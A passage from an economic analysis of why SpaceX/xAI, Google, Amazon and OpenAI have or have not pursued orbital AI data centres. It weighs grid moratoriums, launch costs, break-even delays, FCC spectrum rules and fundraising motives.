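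Other places have set or sought limits too. New York began a year-long halt in July (International Business Times UK, *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*). Maine's legislature voted to stop issuing permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill (Common Dreams, *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025 (Ruddock, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, 2025). On 3 November 2026 voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballots, many of which cap a site at 25 megawatts, a fortieth of a gigawatt (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Texas also elected a new governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a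 political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from a group that campaigns against the data-centre boom.

Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but they may have to wait for the equipment. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, said in December 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029.

None of this had stopped construction by June 2026. American data-centre capacity under construction had grown by 48 per cent since December 2025, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), and an analyst quoted there expects developers to move blocked projects elsewhere. That growth came before the Texas pause and the November votes, however, and finished data centres may still have to wait for electricity.

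Satellites would not necessarily be ready sooner than a data centre on the ground. A gigawatt would take about 8,300 of SpaceX's planned AI1 satellites, four-fifths the number of working Starlink satellites in orbit after seven years of launches. If they are as light as Musk hopes, they would weigh 10,000 tonnes in total and take four and a half years to launch at SpaceX's 2025 rate. At the weight used in McCalip's cost calculator, they would take 12 years. A working Starship that carries 100 tonnes could launch them all in 100 to 270 flights, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can fly the rocket that often. SpaceX's listing documents said the first satellites would come in 2028 at the earliest. A ground site that faces a two-year wait today would open at the end of 2028.

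Building in orbit also does not help a company that is short of chips. It can add computing capacity sooner only if chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of power, and SpaceX says it cannot get nearly enough chips for its plan.

Speed does not seem to be the main reason to build in orbit. Amazon says it cannot meet demand, yet it has no orbital project. xAI had enough spare capacity to rent some to Anthropic and Google, so it hardly needs satellites to train Grok. SpaceX might still want more capacity to rent out, in which case the value of speed depends on the rent it can charge.

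### What two years would be worth

Suppose that a 1 GW data centre earns $10 billion a year. This revenue is assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple. If the company could open the data centre in orbit two years earlier than on the ground, it would gain $20 billion before discounting and running costs. It could then justify paying up to $20 billion more for orbit. The delay on the ground at which the two options break even is

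extra cost of orbit / revenue per year.

The table applies this to the cost estimates from the engineering studies. Its last column assumes revenue of $40 billion a year per gigawatt, based on 400,000 processors each earning the $100,000 a year that Google pays SpaceX.

| Cost estimate for 1 GW | Extra cost of orbit ($ billion) | Break-even delay at $10 billion a year | Break-even delay at $40 billion a year |
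|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's targets, launch at $500 per kg | 0.8 | 1 month | 1 week |
| McCalip's calculator, launch at $500 per kg | 35 | 3.5 years | 11 months |
| McCalip's calculator, launch at $1,500 per kg | 62 | 6.2 years | 19 months |
| Wood Mackenzie | 113 | 11 years | 2.8 years |

At a rent of $10 billion a year, a two-year head start pays for building in orbit only if Starcloud meets its targets. At today's rents, the head start would also pay for it on McCalip's figures, even at roughly the present launch price. But today's rents will no longer apply when the satellites are ready, and rents could fall as SpaceX and others add capacity.

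The calculation also overstates the case for orbit, because satellites wear out. A satellite that starts two years early also reaches the end of its five-year life two years early. On McCalip's original assumptions, 1 GW in orbit costs $66 billion to $81 billion including chips. At $10 billion a year, the company would earn $50 billion before the satellites burned up, so it would lose money however long it had to wait for a ground site. To recover its costs, it would need to earn at least $13 billion to $16 billion a year.

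### A test satellite as a cheap option

Google's reason for starting before launch prices fall is that such a project takes a long time to reach a useful size. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore call it "strategically beneficial to commence work on early milestones". They compare this with how Google developed its Waymo driverless cars and quantum computers.

In the investment models, a company learns whether its project is worth building simply by waiting. But someone has to fly a TPU to find out how it behaves after years in orbit, so waiting alone would not tell Google whether to build. For example, suppose that 1 GW in orbit would save Google $5 billion if its chips last and lose it $10 billion if they do not, with even odds. Without a test, Google should not build, because the expected result is a loss of $2.5 billion. If a test could settle the question first, Google would build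 only in the good case, for an expected gain of $2.5 billion before the cost of the test. Even if the saving were ten years away, that gain would be worth about $1 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Google has not said what its satellite cost, but a refrigerator-sized spacecraft with four chips must cost far less than $1 billion.

A company with this motive should spend little, test the parts it is least sure about, and be willing to stop. Google's programme looks much like that. It tested the chips in a proton beam and the laser equipment on a bench before launching one satellite, and it plans to launch two more in 2027. But a single satellite resolves much less uncertainty than the test in the example, and no satellite can show whether the price of launch will ever fall to $200 per kilogram.

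Google would have the same reason to run these tests if it had no competitors. It even published its radiation results, which a company trying to stay ahead in orbital computing might have kept secret. Others can now learn from them for free, although Amazon would still have to test its own Trainium chips.

SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites is much larger than a small test, but its licence also gives it a cheap option. It has seven years to put the first satellite into service and can abandon the plan if costs stay high. SpaceX told critics that it would begin with far fewer satellites than the maximum.

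### Orbits and radio spectrum

An early claim to orbits or radio frequencies could be valuable, because the best orbits for solar power have nearly constant sunlight and satellites need frequencies that other operators do not disrupt. In its petition against SpaceX's plan, Amazon Leo (2026) suggested that the application was at best a publicity exercise and at worst an attempt to "stake a priority claim" to orbits SpaceX did not intend to use, which regulators call warehousing.

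The FCC's rules would determine how strong such a claim is. For satellites in low orbits, the FCC groups applications for the same frequencies into "processing rounds". Companies in the same round share the frequencies, and companies in later rounds must protect earlier ones from interference. In July 2026 the FCC made these rounds voluntary, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A company that joins a round gets priority over later arrivals, but Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 3* lists the obligations it takes on. It must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as it deploys, and have half its satellites in orbit within six years and all of them within nine. If it misses a deadline, the FCC can lower its priority.

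A company that stays out of the round posts no bond and gets deadlines modelled on international ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 1*. Those are set by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with which governments file plans on behalf of their companies. Later systems generally have to coordinate with those filed earlier. An operator must start using its frequencies within seven years of filing. It then has two years to deploy 10 per cent of its satellites, five to deploy half and seven to deploy them all.

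International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists SpaceX's deadlines for its Starmind constellation, which fall exactly seven, nine, 12 and 14 years after the approval. These intervals suggest that the FCC licensed Starmind on the easier terms for companies outside a processing round. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive all deployment deadlines, the processing round and the bond, according to the agency's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

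SpaceX's filing looks like a weak way to reserve spectrum. The company asked for backup radio links on the condition that they cause no interference to other users and get no protection from interference themselves. Its main links are lasers, which need no radio licence. When Amazon petitioned in March, SpaceX had not yet made the ITU filing it would need for international priority. For its internet satellites, where SpaceX does want protected spectrum, it has a place in the FCC's latest processing rounds, as does Amazon, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators*. Priority for Starmind would have required SpaceX to launch 500,000 satellites in six years instead of 12.

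Being first in an orbit could give SpaceX a practical advantage, because later operators would have to steer around its satellites. No company can own an orbit, and SpaceX says it has never claimed exclusive use of one. It also replies that its constellation would take up only 0.005 per cent of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. That figure is a poor measure of collision risk, since satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometres per second. In the sample layout SpaceX gave the FCC, about half the satellites would fly in near-polar orbits that follow the Sun. At around 725 km, each ring would hold 11,131 satellites, only about 4 km apart.

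But those orbits are not scarce yet. Google's researchers think the dawn-dusk band has room for terawatts of computing, many times what SpaceX plans. Their own example flies at 650 km, below the orbits in SpaceX's sample layout. SpaceX also cannot use the orbits in that layout yet, because they are all above 686 km and it needs further approval to go above 600 km.

Deployment deadlines may also be flexible. In March 2026 Amazon Leo had 212 satellites in orbit and was required to have half of its 3,232 in place by the end of July, according to Via Satellite (2026). Amazon asked the FCC to waive the deadline. If regulators often agree to such requests, a company can hold a claim for longer without building much.

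### SpaceX's own rockets

Launching on Falcon Heavy costs SpaceX roughly $375 per kilogram, while Google would have to pay roughly $1,500. SpaceX can also fill spare space on its rockets with its own satellites, as it has done with Starlink, and its launch costs fall as it launches more. We would therefore expect SpaceX to build in orbit first and on the largest scale, and its rivals to wait or look for a rocket company of their own. That is roughly what has happened, including Altman's reported talks with Stoke Space.

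But $375 is SpaceX's true cost only if it could not have sold the launch to anyone else. If c is the cost of a launch, P its price, and q the share of these launches that customers would have bought, the true cost is

c + q(P − c).

If customers would have bought half the launches, SpaceX's true cost is about $940 per kilogram. If they would have bought all of them, it is $1,500, the same as Google pays. The cost of launching a one-gigawatt data centre that weighs 10,000 tonnes therefore ranges from $3.75 billion, if nobody else wants the launches, to $15 billion, if customers would have bought them all. A launch that SpaceX would otherwise have used for Starlink has a similar hidden cost, because Starlink makes money.

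Few outside customers need hundreds of Starship flights a year, so q could be low once the rocket flies often. SpaceX may then have more launch capacity than it can sell, and using the spare flights for orbital computing would be worthwhile even if it were only slightly profitable. Until Starship flies often, its flights are scarce and Starlink needs them too.

Launch is also only part of the cost. Google estimates that launching on a reusable Starship would cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram and its customers up to $250. At the weight of McCalip's satellites, SpaceX would spend about $5 billion less per gigawatt than a customer paying $250. Building those satellites would cost $22 billion per gigawatt, so SpaceX's experience of mass-producing Starlink satellites may matter more than its rockets.

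### A plan that helps raise money

An orbital plan may also help a company sell shares, even if it never builds anything. SpaceX applied to the FCC three days before it took over xAI and less than five months before it went public. *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, by the research firm Forrester, questions the timing of the application, which came alongside the company's other news. For the trade magazine Via Satellite (2026), the main story is the contrast between Musk's public pitch and SpaceX's warning to investors that the plan may never be commercially viable.

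The benefit could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. SpaceX set out to raise up to $75 billion. If excitement about orbit lifted its share price by 5 per cent, it could raise the same sum and keep shares that would otherwise have sold for about $3.6 billion. Nobody knows the true effect. SpaceX's shares rose by 1.3 per cent to $127.44 on the day of the FCC's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times, but investors may have expected the approval, and shares often move that much in a day.

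If raising money were the only motive, we would expect big announcements before share sales and little hardware afterwards. Starmind partly fits this pattern, since SpaceX had no AI satellites in orbit by late November. But two months after the listing, Musk moved the first launches forward to 2027 and described a simplified Nvidia rack for the satellites. This doesn't rule out fundraising as the only motive, because SpaceX may need more money soon and so still has a reason to keep investors interested. Large orders for parts useful only in orbit would be better evidence that SpaceX means to build.

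This explanation fits the other companies badly. Google sold shares in 2026, but one small satellite can hardly affect the share price of a company that spends about $200 billion a year on capital projects. OpenAI depends most on investors but has no orbital plan, and it would have trouble making one sound credible without a rocket.

### Insurance against a rival's success

A company that expects orbital computing to fail might still spend something on research in case a rival makes it work. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival succeeds, that this would cost an unprepared company $50 billion, and that a small research programme would reduce the loss by a tenth. The programme would then be worth up to $250 million. These numbers are invented but fairly generous, and even with them, complete protection would be worth only $2.5 billion. That is far too little to justify building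 a constellation, which on McCalip's figures would add $35 billion to the company's costs for each gigawatt in orbit.

A company that builds in orbit as insurance against its rivals, rather than as a test it would run anyway, would start after they did and stop if they gave up. Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, more than two months before SpaceX's application, so it was not responding to that. Blue Origin's application for 51,600 satellites, made less than two months after SpaceX's, is the closest to a response, but the company must have begun its design before it applied, and we do not know when.

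Google's SpaceX shares are better insurance against a rival's success in orbit. If that success made SpaceX worth a fifth more, a $100 billion stake would gain $20 billion. Amazon has no such stake and has taken the cheaper step of asking the regulator to reject SpaceX's plan.

### The same competition, different choices

All four companies face much the same competition for AI customers, but they differ in what orbit would cost them and in what else they could do with the money. Competition alone cannot explain why two went to orbit and two stayed on the ground.

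xAI belongs to a company with rockets, a satellite factory and a need to raise a lot of capital. SpaceX's own rockets and the value of the plan to investors therefore explain its choice better than a shortage of capacity does. Google has no rocket, but it has its own chips to test and enough money that a satellite hardly shows in its accounts. Its choice looks most like a cheap option.

Amazon also has its own chips and plenty of revenue, so it could afford a similar test. However, it is short of satellites for Amazon Leo, and any launch it can get is worth more for that network. Its customers want capacity now, and it can fill new data centres on the ground as fast as it opens them. If orbital computing becomes cheap, Amazon can buy launches later, possibly from Blue Origin. It risks being late, but by Google's estimate it has until about 2035.

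OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so its suppliers decide where to build. To build its own satellites, it would have to raise money from investors for something that could not help train its next model. Altman's interest in a rocket company suggests that he saw some value in starting early, but he evidently did not think it was worth the price at the time.

These differences do not rule out rivalry as a motive, because in a contest a company with lower costs should spend more than the others, and one with high enough costs should not enter at all.

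### Cheaper ways round the grid

Critics can argue that orbit distracts companies from easier solutions. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power* that the pause exempts projects that bring their own power and those outside ERCOT's territory, such as in El Paso. A developer in Texas could install gas turbines beside the data centre or build in another state.

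A company could also pay far more than usual for power on the ground and still spend less than in orbit. Gas plants in America cost very roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in 2025, or $2 billion to $3 billion for a gigawatt. McCalip's ground data centre already runs on natural gas and is still $35 billion cheaper than his orbital one. A developer could pay several times the usual price to get turbines sooner, or combine smaller engines with solar panels and batteries. If a gigawatt really earns $40 billion a year, opening even three months earlier would be worth $10 billion. High rents therefore strengthen the case for expensive power on the ground at least as much as the case for satellites.

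On-site power does not remove every obstacle to building a data centre. Many residents oppose nearby data centres even when the sites generate their own electricity, according to CNA, because they worry about health risks such as asthma in their children. Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide. A local cap of 25 megawatts could block a large site however it is powered, and a statewide ban on construction like the one Hinojosa promised would stop even projects that do not connect to the grid.

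Orbit becomes more attractive if demand for AI keeps growing until companies run out of acceptable places to build on Earth. Phillip Metzger, a physicist at the University of Central Florida and former NASA scientist, thinks sceptics underestimate this. But he says data centres in space will not make sense very soon unless AI grows exponentially, according to The Straits Times' *Building data centres in space*.

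Orbital computing has so far diverted little money. Google's test is tiny beside its capital spending, and SpaceX's AI budget has produced data centres on the ground but no AI satellites in orbit. The cost would become serious if SpaceX began launching chips that it could have used on the ground. At the rent Google pays, SpaceX would lose about $50,000 for each processor that spent six months waiting for a launch.
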